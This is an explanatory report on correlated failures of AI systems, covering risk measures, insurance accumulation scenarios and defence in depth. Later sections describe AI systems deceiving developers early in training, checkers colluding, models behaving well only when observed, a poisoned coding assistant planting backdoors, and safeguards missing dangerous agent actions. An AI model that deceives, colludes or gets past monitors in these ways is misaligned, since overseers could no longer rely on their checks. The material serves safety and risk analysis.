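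Wang and Zitikis derived expected shortfall from an axiom that rules out any reward for this kind of concentration. For certain dependent losses, it requires the score of the combined loss to equal the sum of the individual scores. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion*, replaced this axiom with a weaker one, aversion to concentration, which doesn't prescribe a formula. They proved that only expected shortfall satisfies the weaker axiom together with three standard conditions.

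### The worst alternative probability model

A convex measure can also serve as a stress test. Föllmer and Schied proved that when the number of possible outcomes is finite, every convex measure has the form

R(X) = largest value of [expected loss under Q − penalty for Q]

Here Q is any probability distribution over the outcomes. The penalty is normally higher for less plausible models, so an extreme model determines the score only if its expected loss is high enough to make up for its penalty. This is called the dual form of the measure.

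If the measure is coherent, the penalty is either zero or infinite, so each model is either allowed or excluded. *Convex Capital Requirements for Large Portfolios* (Föllmer and Knispel, 2011) gives the rule that, for expected shortfall over the worst 5 percent, the allowed models are those that make no outcome more than 20 times as likely as it was originally. For the chatbots that fail together, the worst allowed model raises the chance of failure from 4 to 80 percent, which gives an expected loss of 160. For the independent pair, it raises the chance of a double failure from 0.16 to 3.2 percent and assigns the other 96.8 percent to a single failure, which gives an expected loss of 103.2, the same as before.

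The entropic measure has a more gradual penalty. Its formula is

R(X) = (1/g) × ln(average of e^(gX))

where g is a positive number that sets how much weight large losses get. The penalty is 1/g times the relative entropy of Q, which is the average of ln(Q/P) under Q, where P is the original model. It is zero if Q equals P and grows as the two move apart.

Take g = 0.01 and the two chatbots that fail together. The average of e^(gX) is 0.96 + 0.04e², or 1.2556. Its logarithm is 0.228, so the score is 22.8. The dual form gives the same result:

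| Chance of joint failure under Q | Expected loss | Penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (original model) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 10% | 20 | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| 23.5% | 47.1 | 24.3 | 22.8 |
| 50% | 100 | 93.7 | 6.3 |

The independent pair scores 13.3, so the entropic measure also gives the right order. But 13.3 is exactly twice the score of a single chatbot. Föllmer and Knispel point out that the entropic score of combined independent losses is always the sum of their individual scores, so pooling never lowers the score per system. With 10,000 independent chatbots, the score is still 6.6 each, although the average loss is almost always close to 4. By contrast, expected shortfall per chatbot falls from 80 for one chatbot to 8.5 for 100 and 4.4 for 10,000.

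A company can also game the entropic measure by reporting one deployment as several. The chatbots that fail together score 22.8 as one deployment. If the company reports them as two deployments and adds the scores, the total is 13.3. With ten equal parts, the total is 8.8, close to the expected loss of 8, although the same fault would still affect every part at once. Tsanakas shows that dropping positive homogeneity can create an incentive to split a portfolio indefinitely.

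When an insurer charges for each action an AI agent takes, a company might try to pay less by splitting one action into several smaller ones. Hao-Hsuan Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, suggests a way to prevent this. The contract fixes a boundary, such as one legal entity over a set period, and each action costs whatever it adds to the charge for the total exposure inside that boundary. If the charge is the square of the exposure, one action of size 10 costs 100, and ten actions of size 1 cost 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 19, which is also 100. The company could still save by routing actions through a second legal entity, unless the contract counts both together.

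### What changes for AI agents

Nagaraj and Lee keep convexity for AI agents but drop positive homogeneity, because harm can more than double when a deployment doubles. Suppose a person can check 100 flagged actions a day and stops 90 percent of the harmful ones she checks. If an agent produces 100 flagged actions, 10 of them harmful, one harmful action gets through. If the company doubles the deployment, there are 200 flagged actions, 20 of them harmful, but she can still check only 100. One harmful action gets through from the half she checks and ten from the half she doesn't, so the harm is eleven times as great.

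This is a good reason not to double the old score, but it doesn't rule out a coherent measure. Positive homogeneity applies when every loss doubles, and doubling this deployment more than doubles the losses. Expected shortfall would reflect the overload if the company recalculated the losses for the larger deployment. Nagaraj and Lee themselves use expected shortfall in the part of their model that they solve.

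They also reinterpret the penalty in the dual form. Because an attacker chooses what goes wrong, the penalty measures the cost of the attack instead of its implausibility. The worst case is the attack that does the most harm for its cost. In their simulation, a moderate push on every weakness at once raised harm to between 1.5 and 2.3 times the company's limits. Raising the correlation between sessions from 0.55 to 0.80 breached none of these limits. However, the limits applied to single sessions, and correlation affects the total harm over many sessions, so a company also needs a limit for its whole fleet.

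The treatment of reserves departs further from finance. In a standard risk measure, holding a reserve of m lowers the score by m. Nagaraj and Lee argue that this rule holds only if the loss is in the same unit as the reserve and money paid later can make up for it. If a chatbot leaks medical records, a reserve can pay compensation, but it can't make the records private again. The reserve still covers the insurer's loss, which is the compensation itself. It would also cover much of the harm from a transfer that can't be recalled, so such a transfer is a weaker example of irreversible harm than the leak.

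Their measure gives the set of safeguard combinations that keep every type of harm within its limit, rather than a required reserve. They prove that if the expected shortfall from irreversible actions alone exceeds the limit, the only remedy is to prevent those actions, for example by removing the agent's permission to make the transfer. The proof assumes that human review can't stop them. If review stops some, the expected shortfall falls in proportion to the share stopped. In the worst attack scenario of their worked example, the expected shortfall is about $148,000 and the limit is $2,500, so review would have to stop more than 98 percent of these actions.

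### Scoring the shared and own parts separately

Treating a fleet's failures as either wholly independent or wholly shared can badly misstate its risk. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, a single agent needs cover of $2,245 at the 99 percent level. In a fleet of 256, each agent needs $153 if the agents are independent and $782 if they share a base model. Nagaraj and Lee call the failures in the shared-model fleet nearly comonotonic and recommend charging it the sum of the agents' separate charges. That would be $2,245 per agent, almost three times the $782 in their simulation, because it ignores the large part of each agent's risk that averages out across the fleet.

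An insurer can avoid both mistakes by splitting each system's loss into a shared part and a system-specific part, as in the common-shock model. It adds up the shared parts across the fleet and calculates the expected shortfall of that total. It then does the same for the system-specific parts and adds the two results. Because expected shortfall is subadditive, this sum is never lower than the expected shortfall of the fleet's total loss.

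Suppose that each year there is a 1 percent chance of a failure that affects the whole fleet, and each system also has a 3 percent chance of failing on its own. Either kind of failure causes a loss of 100 for each system affected. The table shows the risk scores per system for the worst 5 percent of years.

| Number of systems | Shared part | Own part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
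| 10 | 20 | 17.5 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 20 | 6.9 | 26.9 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 3.4 | 23.4 |

The idiosyncratic part falls toward its expected value of 3, so the total approaches 23, the lower bound given by the common-shock theorem. With 100 systems, the exact expected shortfall is 26.3, so adding the two scores overstates it only slightly. The insurer would get 8.5 if it treated every failure as independent and 80 if it treated every failure as shared.

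The separate scores also help the insurer decide what to ask of its customers. With 100 systems, eliminating all the systems' own failures would lower the total by 6.9, while halving the chance of the shared failure would lower it by 10. The entropic measure would be a poor choice for scoring the systems' own failures, because pooling independent losses does not reduce the risk it measures.

### When the joint distribution is wrong

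All of these scores depend on the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of failures. If the insurer knows only that each chatbot fails in 4 percent of years and assumes independence, it will calculate an expected shortfall of 103.2. If the chatbots share a model and always fail together, the correct figure is 160.

Looking for the worst alternative model doesn't fix this error. For expected shortfall, the worst allowed model raises the chance of a double failure from 0.16 to 3.2 percent, which is still below the true 4 percent. For the entropic measure with g = 0.01, the worst model raises each chatbot's chance of failure to 10.2 percent but keeps the two independent, so the chance of a double failure is only about 1 percent. If the original distribution gives a double failure zero probability, so does the worst model under either measure.

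Even an insurer that has identified the shared cause may not know its probability. Nagaraj and Lee call estimating such inputs the central unsolved problem of their approach, partly because attackers try to make past failure rates a poor guide to future ones. An insurer with no credible estimate of how often the systems fail together can calculate the worst score that their separate failure rates allow.

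## Worst-case scenarios when the correlation is unknown

Suppose a company has tested three safeguards separately and found that each fails 1 percent of the time, but has never tested them together. If their failures are independent, all three fail at once one time in a million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from 0 to 1 percent, so the one-in-a-million estimate could be ten thousand times too low.

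### What separate failure rates allow

All three safeguards can fail together only when the first one fails, which happens 1 percent of the time. The chance that all three fail therefore can't exceed the failure rate of the most reliable safeguard. It reaches that limit if a single shared cause is behind every failure.

The lower limit comes from counting the safeguards that work. The chance that at least one works can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of working. For three safeguards that each work 99 percent of the time, the sum is 297 percent, which rules nothing out, and the three may never fail together. If each worked only 20 percent of the time, at least one would work in at most 60 percent of cases, so all three would fail in at least 40 percent. For n safeguards with failure rates p₁ to pₙ, the limits are

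max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ chance that all fail ≤ smallest of p₁ to pₙ

A majority vote can do worse than a single safeguard. Three safeguards that each fail in 1 percent of cases produce an average of 0.03 failures per case, and the vote fails only when at least two of them fail on the same case. The vote can therefore fail in up to 1.5 percent of cases, which happens if the safeguards always fail in pairs.

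### Why testing pairs is not enough

Suppose the company now tests the safeguards two at a time and finds that each pair fails together in 0.1 percent of cases, a correlation of about 0.09. The table shows two arrangements that fit these results.

| Safeguards that fail | First arrangement | Second arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 97.2% |
| Exactly one | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Exactly two | 0.3% | 0 |
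| All three | 0 | 0.1% |

The tests lower the upper limit on how often all three systems fail together from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, because all three can't fail together more often than any two of them do. But the tests can't show whether all three fail together once in a thousand cases or never.

### Ordinary days and extreme ones

A model fitted to ordinary days can also miss joint failures on the worst days. Many risk models link losses through normal distributions, as Vasicek's model of loan defaults does. Suppose two systems' daily losses are linked in this way with a correlation of 0.5. When the first system has a day among its worst 1 percent, the second has a 13 percent chance of having one among its own worst 1 percent. For the worst 0.1 percent, the chance is about 5 percent, and it approaches zero as the days become more extreme. But two systems whose losses are unrelated on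 ordinary days can still both fail on the worst day if a model they share receives a faulty update.

*Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) gives an example with 1,000 borrowers who each have a 1 percent chance of default, with a correlation below 0.1 between them. At the 99.9 percent level, the worst-case value at risk is 50 times what a lender would calculate if no once-in-a-thousand-years event had happened yet.

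With these numbers, every borrower could default in just over one year in a thousand, with defaults independent in all other years. A lender who had seen only the other years would estimate value at risk at about 20 defaults, when the true figure is 1,000. There is about a 90 percent chance that a century of records would include no year in which every borrower defaulted.

### Worst-case value at risk and expected shortfall

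An insurer that knows only how often each system fails can still ask which pattern of failures gives the worst risk score. Value at risk is usually not at its worst when all the systems fail together. Suppose 100 chatbots each have a 1 percent chance per year of a failure that costs 1 unit.

| How the failures coincide | Value at risk, 95 percent | Expected shortfall, worst 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
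| Independently | 3 | 3.4 |
| All 100 in one year out of 100 | 0 | 20 |
| 19 at a time, in one year out of 19 | 19 | 19 |

Value at risk does not count the year in which all 100 fail because it is too rare. The score is highest when the failures are spread evenly over slightly more than 5 percent of years, with 19 failures in one year out of 19 (5.3 percent). Twenty at a time could occur in only 5 percent of years, which is just too rare to affect the score.

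Real losses vary in size, so the worst arrangement seldom has a simple formula. *Model uncertainty and VaR aggregation* (Embrechts, Puccetti and Rüschendorf, 2013) presents an algorithm that computes bounds on value at risk for large portfolios. It puts each system's simulated losses in a column, with each row representing one possible year. It then repeatedly reorders the losses within each column, placing the largest in the rows where the other columns have the smallest totals. According to Actuarial Review, the aim is to make the totals in the bad years as nearly equal as possible, because the smallest of them determines value at risk.

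Suppose three systems each have losses of 1, 2 and 3 in their three worst years. If losses of the same size coincide, the yearly totals are 3, 6 and 9, and value at risk is the smallest total, 3. If each year instead has one loss of each size, every total is 6 and value at risk doubles. The rearrangement algorithm finds arrangements close to the highest possible value at risk but isn't guaranteed to find the highest. Hofert, Memartoluie and colleagues (2015), in *Improved Algorithms for Computing Worst Value-at-Risk*, warn of numerical problems in implementing it.

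The worst-case expected shortfall of a combined loss needs no algorithm to calculate, because it is the sum of the individual expected shortfalls. In the example, the average total over the three bad years is 6 in both arrangements, and no arrangement can raise it. Each of the 100 chatbots has an expected shortfall of 0.2, so the worst case for all of them is 20. An insurer can calculate this limit from separate failure records alone, but the limit doesn't include any reduction in risk from pooling.

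### Building a scenario around a faulty update

These bounds give the size of a possible loss but not its cause. To build a scenario, the analyst first chooses a shared cause, lists everything that depends on it, specifies the loss if all of that fails together, and then asks which safeguards would still work. The example below uses invented figures for an insurer with 1,000 software companies as customers.

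A supplier updates a widely used model. The new version works normally, except that it no longer detects when a program change lets one customer read another's records. Nobody discovers the fault for three weeks.

The insurer's records show that 400 of the companies use this model to review code. Another 100 use a different supplier's review tool, and the insurer has to ask that supplier to learn that the tool runs on the same model. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum of CyberCube, explains why such lists are hard to compile. An outside scan may reveal that a company uses Claude, but not what for, and answers to a questionnaire soon go out of date. CyberCube has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells risk models to insurers, but the insurer in this example would face the same difficulty.

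The insurer calculates the joint loss by assuming that all 500 companies accept such a flaw, attackers find it, and each company loses $1 million, for a total of $500 million. The insurer doesn't multiply this by the probability of the update, because in this scenario the update has already happened. The cost per company could also be higher than in an isolated incident, since all 500 would need security specialists at the same time.

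Finally, the insurer sorts the 500 companies by their main protection.

| Main protection | Companies | Does it still work? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reviewer on the same model | 150 | No | $150 million |
| Second reviewer on another developer's model | 50 | Unknown | $0–50 million |
| Checking program with a fixed rule for this flaw | 100 | Yes | $0 |
| A month's wait before adopting updates | 100 | Yes, if someone finds the fault in time | $0 |
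| None | 100 | – | $100 million |

The loss is between $250 million and $300 million. If the insurer had assumed that every safeguard works, it would have expected a loss of only $100 million. The estimate also depends on how quickly someone finds the fault. If that takes six weeks, the companies that wait a month adopt the faulty version too, and the loss rises to between $350 million and $400 million.

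Insurers call a build-up of many claims from one event accumulation. Laux and colleagues' examples of such events include a flawed model version, a poisoned data source, an outage and the withdrawal of a model. In June 2026, for example, the US government forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 after it had been available for three days. The model returned on 1 July with new safeguards.

### How insurers cap the loss

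Gen Re, a company that insures insurers, shows how a contract can limit an accumulated loss without an estimate of its probability. In its hypothetical example, an insurer has 10,000 cyber policies, each with a limit of $2 million. It collects $150 million a year in premiums, and ordinary incidents cost it about $50 million a year. However, 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and someone has poisoned its model so that it recommends code with a hidden way in for attackers. If attackers used it against all 4,000 customers at once, the insurer could owe $8 billion.

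Gen Re's remedy is to lower the limit to $100,000 per policy for losses from a shared software source. The coding assistant could then cost the insurer at most $400 million, or 267 percent of a year's premiums. Ordinary losses bring the total to 300 percent, about the level at which many reinsurance contracts cap the reinsurer's payments. If the insurer has overlooked some of the assistant's users, the policy limit still keeps the loss from the event to at most $1 billion, even if it hits all 10,000 customers.

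Such a cap protects the insurer and reinsurers such as Gen Re, but it doesn't reduce the damage. A customer that loses $2 million would receive $100,000 and bear the other $1.9 million itself.

Some insurers go further and exclude AI losses altogether. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says more than 60 American insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It cites news reports that state regulators approved more than 80 percent of such requests. Insurers with approval might not use the exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the report, which recommends licensing independent organisations to verify AI systems, an idea Fathom developed.

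Other insurers have begun to offer AI cover, but mostly for failures at a single company. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Several products advertise cover for false answers from a model, but none covers the combined loss when one model's failure hits many policyholders. The comparison relies on public descriptions, so actual contracts may cover less than it suggests.

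Leung and colleagues expect contracts and the use of second suppliers to spread first, followed by pools in which companies in one industry share losses. Catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest for taking on the risk of a disaster, would need an agreed way to tell when an AI disaster has occurred. An outage or the withdrawal of a model is easy to observe, but may be a poor measure of policyholders' losses.

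### A public backstop

Governments support insurance against some disasters that could exceed what private insurers can pay. CSIS recommends preparing a similar backstop for AI, modelled on the American law for nuclear accidents. Under that law, each nuclear operator covers the first layer of losses, the industry jointly pays for a second layer after an accident, and the government provides a backstop for losses beyond both.

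CSIS cites a possible layered insurance scheme for AI, with a first layer of about $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. The figures come from a report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and would benefit from a larger market. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, AIUC estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage. If the industry pool covered $20 billion, the government could have to pay the remaining $80 billion or so.

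A law for AI would be harder to write than the one for nuclear power. The United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places, whereas one faulty model could affect thousands of companies in unrelated industries. The law would have to specify which failures count, how large the total loss must be and who certifies the event. As an example of the disputes unclear wording can cause, CSIS cites the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers for years over whether an exclusion for war applied to $1.4 billion in losses from a cyberattack.

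The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will develop, as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. But a backstop can encourage companies to take more risk even if it never pays out. The AIUC report warns that the government's backstop for terrorism insurance has had this effect. A large first layer would reduce the problem by leaving companies with more to lose.

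Governments could also back insurance for digital disasters in general. FDD (2026), another Washington think tank, proposes a federal reinsurance programme for cyber losses, with a cap on what the government pays and a way to recover the money afterwards. Payments would be triggered by total losses, which would avoid some disputes over what caused them. But the programme would be limited to risks that cyber insurance already covers, so it might not help when a model gives bad advice without having been attacked.

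### Exercises for many institutions at once

Financial authorities are starting to rehearse AI incidents that affect several institutions. After a committee of British MPs called for AI-specific stress tests, Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, replied in April 2026 that such tests are valuable. Her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) describes work to add AI scenarios to the Bank's cyber and operational tests. The Bank and its foreign counterparts are also developing simulations to study when AI trading agents might act alike and worsen a market crisis.

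Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience test. A separate exercise will examine how the authorities coordinate responses to simultaneous cyber incidents. In October 2026, G7 finance leaders also agreed to hold exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks, according to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*.

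These plans centre on attacks. A malfunctioning shared model would test the authorities differently, because no intruder would set off an alarm and each bank's systems would appear to run normally. Organisers could adapt the faulty-update scenario by giving each bank only its own records. They could then measure how long the banks take to find the common cause, and check whether anyone has the authority to tell them all to restore the earlier version.

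Even that exercise would leave out some common causes. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of this group of officials and industry experts noted that firms can suffer correlated failures even if their AI models differ.

### Whether the worst case is too cautious

Planning for the worst case can lead to poor decisions. For the company with three safeguards, the worst case is a 1 percent chance that all fail, the same as with one safeguard. A fourth safeguard that also fails 1 percent of the time wouldn't lower this limit, but making one of the existing three ten times as reliable would lower it to 0.1 percent. If failures are independent, adding the fourth safeguard is better because it reduces the chance of total failure a hundredfold instead of tenfold. A company that looks only at the worst case would add a safeguard only if it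 was more reliable than all the others.

For the insurer of a thousand chatbots, the worst-case expected shortfall is nearly twelve times what it would be if the chatbots failed independently. Leung and colleagues argue that nobody would pay a premium high enough to cover the largest possible loss from a shared model.

Even partial information can narrow the bounds. Suppose the company runs all three safeguards on 10,000 test cases and never sees all three fail on the same case. The true rate of joint failure on similar cases is then probably below 0.03 percent, far below the 1 percent that the separate failure rates allow. That limit is still 300 times the rate for independent failures, but it may be low enough for the company to make a decision.

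Embrechts and colleagues found that knowing only that losses tend to rise together usually does little to lower the upper bound on value at risk, while knowing how groups of losses behave jointly can lower it a great deal. Knowing that the correlation is low may not lower the bound much either, as the example of the thousand borrowers shows. *Model-free bounds on Value-at-Risk using extreme value information and statistical distances* (2016) therefore uses information about extreme values. Getting such information about AI systems could mean testing them together on corrupted inputs and simulated faulty updates as well as on ordinary work.

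The other reply is to rank scenarios by plausibility. An outage has already taken down several AI services at once. A faulty update to one model requires a mistake by only one supplier, while unrelated faulty updates from three developers in the same week would require three mistakes, so the insurer can reasonably give that scenario less weight. The penalty in the dual form of a convex risk measure makes the same kind of adjustment numerically. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, notes that cyber insurers relied on scenarios before they had long claims records, and expects AI insurance to develop similarly.

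A ranking still depends on judgement and can't supply a reliable premium. Gen Re argues that there is no record from which to estimate the probability of the largest AI failures. But some decisions don't require a probability. If the insurer in the faulty-update example can pay only $200 million, it knows that a loss of $250 million to $300 million would ruin it. It can lower its limits, buy reinsurance or cover fewer companies that depend on that model, without knowing whether such an update will happen once in ten years or once in a thousand.

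## Whether safeguards for AI share failure modes

A developer whose AI system could cause a catastrophe has to rely on imperfect safeguards. The usual approach is defence in depth, which means using several safeguards in the hope that at least one holds. Safety engineers often picture each safeguard as a slice of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

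Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety documents that mention defence in depth, according to the magazine Foom. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an increasingly common arrangement in which developers train a model to be safe, then add input and output filters and other monitors.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the combined risk of several safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, independently of one another, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the risk is 10 percent, and a single safeguard that fails 1 percent of the time would be ten times safer.

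### Seven techniques and seven conditions

Dung and Mai, who work in philosophy and machine learning, compare seven techniques for making AI systems safe through their training or design. Four of them fit the way developers build models today:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
- AI feedback: another AI rates the answers, following principles that people wrote.
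- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, which ideally ends up performing better than its supervisor.
- Representation engineering: developers find patterns of activity inside a model that go with concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.

The other three would change how developers build models:

- Debate: two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge picks the winner.
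- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined result.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

They then consider seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- High cost: developers can't or won't accept the technique's cost, such as a less capable system.
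- Capability jumps: AI systems become extremely capable, or improve very suddenly.
- Early deception: systems begin pretending to share their developers' goals early in training.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check each other cooperate instead.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- Hard evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
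- Bad generalisation: a model that behaved well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

The table shows which conditions give each technique a non-negligible chance of failing.

| Technique | High cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
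| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are all cheap, but they share five conditions under which they can fail. A developer that uses all three therefore has less protection than three independent techniques would provide. Every technique except Scientist AI is vulnerable to bad generalisation. Scientist AI and representation engineering are the only pair with no failure condition in common, but it is unclear whether Scientist AI can be combined with current methods.

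Some of the table's entries are debatable. It lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that AIs working on separate parts of a task might deceive and collude. High cost also differs from the other conditions because it makes developers avoid a technique, whereas the others make a technique fail in use.

### Debate and representation engineering

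If one system in a debate tries to mislead the judge, the other can win by exposing the deception. Mathematical results show that, under idealised assumptions, honest debaters can win even against much stronger opponents. Dung and Mai therefore conclude that debate can withstand early deception.

Debate loses that protection if the debaters collude. It also requires a judge who can tell which side is right, which is difficult if judging arguments is nearly as hard as making them, or if the systems become far more capable than people. Dung and Mai compare the second case to gorillas judging a debate between humans. They also see no reason to expect debate to prevent emergent misalignment, since the systems would probably still go through pretraining. A system that learned to be honest in debates also might not be honest elsewhere.

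Representation engineering has nearly the opposite weaknesses. It doesn't rely on one AI to check another, so collusion is not a concern, and it doesn't require anyone to judge difficult answers. Dung and Mai expect it to keep working as models become more capable. It could probably also guard against emergent misalignment, which researchers have linked to internal patterns associated with "evil" characters.

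However, developers apply this technique only after a model has acquired its abilities. If the model already deceives people by then, it may distort the technique's results too. Training a model on these internal patterns might also teach it to deceive more effectively, which is a form of bad generalisation.

Only bad generalisation clearly threatens both techniques, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. They know of no highly capable system that developers have trained through debate.

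Debate and representation engineering may be less complementary than they appear in the table. Debate compensates for representation engineering's vulnerability to deception only if the debaters don't collude, and systems that deceive their developers may be especially likely to collude. If deception and collusion occur together, both techniques could fail.

Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical. They don't estimate how likely each condition is, how often it would defeat a technique, or how strongly the failures are correlated. A "yes" could mean a 2 percent or a 90 percent chance of failure. They call the analysis exploratory and expect experiments to change it.

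### More caution and different research

Dung and Mai conclude that a catastrophe is more likely if safety techniques fail under the same conditions than if they fail independently. They also conclude that, other things being equal, shared failure conditions should make developers more cautious about building and releasing systems that could cause a catastrophe. This matters most for a developer that has treated each added technique as a separate layer of protection. Dung told Foom that there has been little systematic thinking about what defence in depth means for AI.

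The second conclusion is that researchers should often favour a technique whose failures are less correlated with those of other techniques, even if it fails more often. A calculation shows when this is right. Suppose a developer's current safeguard misses 100 of every 1,000 dangerous actions that an AI agent attempts, and the developer can add one of two others:

| Added safeguard | Misses out of all 1,000 | Misses out of the 100 that the current safeguard misses |
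|---|---|---|
| Stronger, more correlated | 50 | 40 |
| Weaker, independent | 200 | 20 |

The weaker safeguard is the better choice because it leaves 20 dangerous actions unstopped instead of 40. Its much higher overall miss rate doesn't matter here, since the current safeguard already stops the other 900.

However, an independent safeguard that missed more than 40 percent of actions would be worse than the stronger one. The calculation also assumes that the current safeguard keeps working. If it stopped, the stronger safeguard would let through 50 actions and the weaker one 200. The stronger one is therefore the better choice if the current safeguard is not working more than about 12 percent of the time.

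Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a similar pattern in tests on 560 agent actions that safeguards should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 59 actions, including 29 that both missed. A list of 174 text patterns missed 75 actions but shared only seven misses with one of the judges. Adding the list to that judge would have left seven dangerous actions unblocked, compared with 29 if the second judge were added instead, although the list was less accurate on its own. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference.

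Improving one safeguard doesn't necessarily improve the whole system. An extension to the list reduced the list's misses by at least a fifth, but caught nothing that had got past any three of the four main judges in the study. Researchers who want to reduce overall risk should therefore measure a safeguard's progress on the cases that other safeguards miss.

The list's advantage depended on the type of action. On 87 actions of a kind it covered poorly, it missed 46 and was no longer clearly a better addition than a second judge. Its developers had also adjusted it using many of the other test actions, which probably inflated its results. Yang detected no correlation between the list's misses and the judges', but could not establish that the misses were independent. The tests didn't include attackers who adapt to the safeguards.

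### When related models write, defend and test software

A software company might use related models to write its code, defend it and test it for weaknesses. Ghanem argues that the models defending and testing the code tend to miss the same flaws that the model writing it tends to introduce. An established standard for independent verification requires technical, managerial and financial independence, but two organisations can meet all three requirements while using the same model.

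Ghanem lists six things that the roles may share: training data, base model, training procedure and supplier, tools and prompts, method of checking, and the standard they check against. Switching suppliers changes the training procedure and may change the base model, but much of the training data will probably still overlap.

To measure independence, Ghanem proposes testing a checker on flaws from the model that wrote the code and on flaws planted by someone else:

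ratio = miss rate on the writer's own flaws / miss rate on planted flaws

In the fault-tree example, each reviewer missed 1 percent of the test flaws but 1.9 percent of the coding agent's own flaws, a ratio of 1.9. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio suggests shared blind spots.

Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each type of flaw. Suppose a checker misses 10 percent of planted flaws of every type. The writer makes 160 memory errors, and the checker misses 16 of them. The writer also makes 40 errors in access rules, and the checker misses 20 of those. The overall ratio is 1.8, but the separate ratios are 1 for memory errors and 5 for access rules. The company would need a different checker only for the access rules.

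A high ratio doesn't prove that the models share a blind spot, because planted flaws may be easier to find. As with benchmark questions, testing people on both sets would help tell these explanations apart. A ratio of 1 doesn't show that a checker is good, either, since one that misses 90 percent of the flaws in both sets would also score 1.

Many tests of AI systems measure only the miss rate on planted flaws. Ghanem cites a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which automated systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities without human help. That 14 percent miss rate doesn't show how many flaws the systems would miss in code written by related models. Ghanem hypothesizes that all three roles fail together but reports no new experiment.

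Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, studied two of these roles, writing code and testing it, with five language models. When a model wrote tests in the same session as its faulty code, the tests detected about 14 percent of the faults. Tests written in a new session from only the task description detected 25 percent. Asking models to reason step by step or check their own tests didn't remove the disadvantage of seeing the code.

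The same models wrote the tests in both cases, so shared training can't explain this gap. The faulty code influenced the tests, so this is a cascade, and hiding the code from the models prevents it. But even the tests written without the code missed 75 percent of the faults. Some of these were hard to find, because the researchers chose faults that few existing tests exposed. Others may come from blind spots that the model has in both roles.

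### Safeguards of different kinds

The seven techniques that Dung and Mai compare all work through a model's training or design. Dung and Mai left out monitoring, testing and governance, but consider them promising additions because they work so differently. For example, if an agent has no permission to delete a database, mistakes in its training can't cause it to do so. An engineer could set the permissions wrongly, but that would usually be a separate cause of failure. The two causes would be less separate if a related model wrote the access rules.

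Training and testing are less independent of each other because both rely on observed behaviour. A model that behaves well only when observed could defeat both.

Human reviewers have different knowledge from AI models, but they may adopt an AI's mistakes if they see its verdict first. Ghanem therefore recommends that they record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Human review also protects only against actions that somebody reviews. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human. Its miss rate was 1.4 percent if those referrals counted as caught and 9.8 percent if they didn't.

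### How much protection partial overlap leaves

Two techniques vulnerable to the same condition may not both fail every time it occurs, just as two program versions may not both fail on a hard input. Suppose techniques fail only during early deception, which occurs in 10 percent of cases, and each then fails half the time, independently of the others. One technique fails in 5 percent of cases, three all fail in 1.25 percent, and ten all fail in about 0.01 percent.

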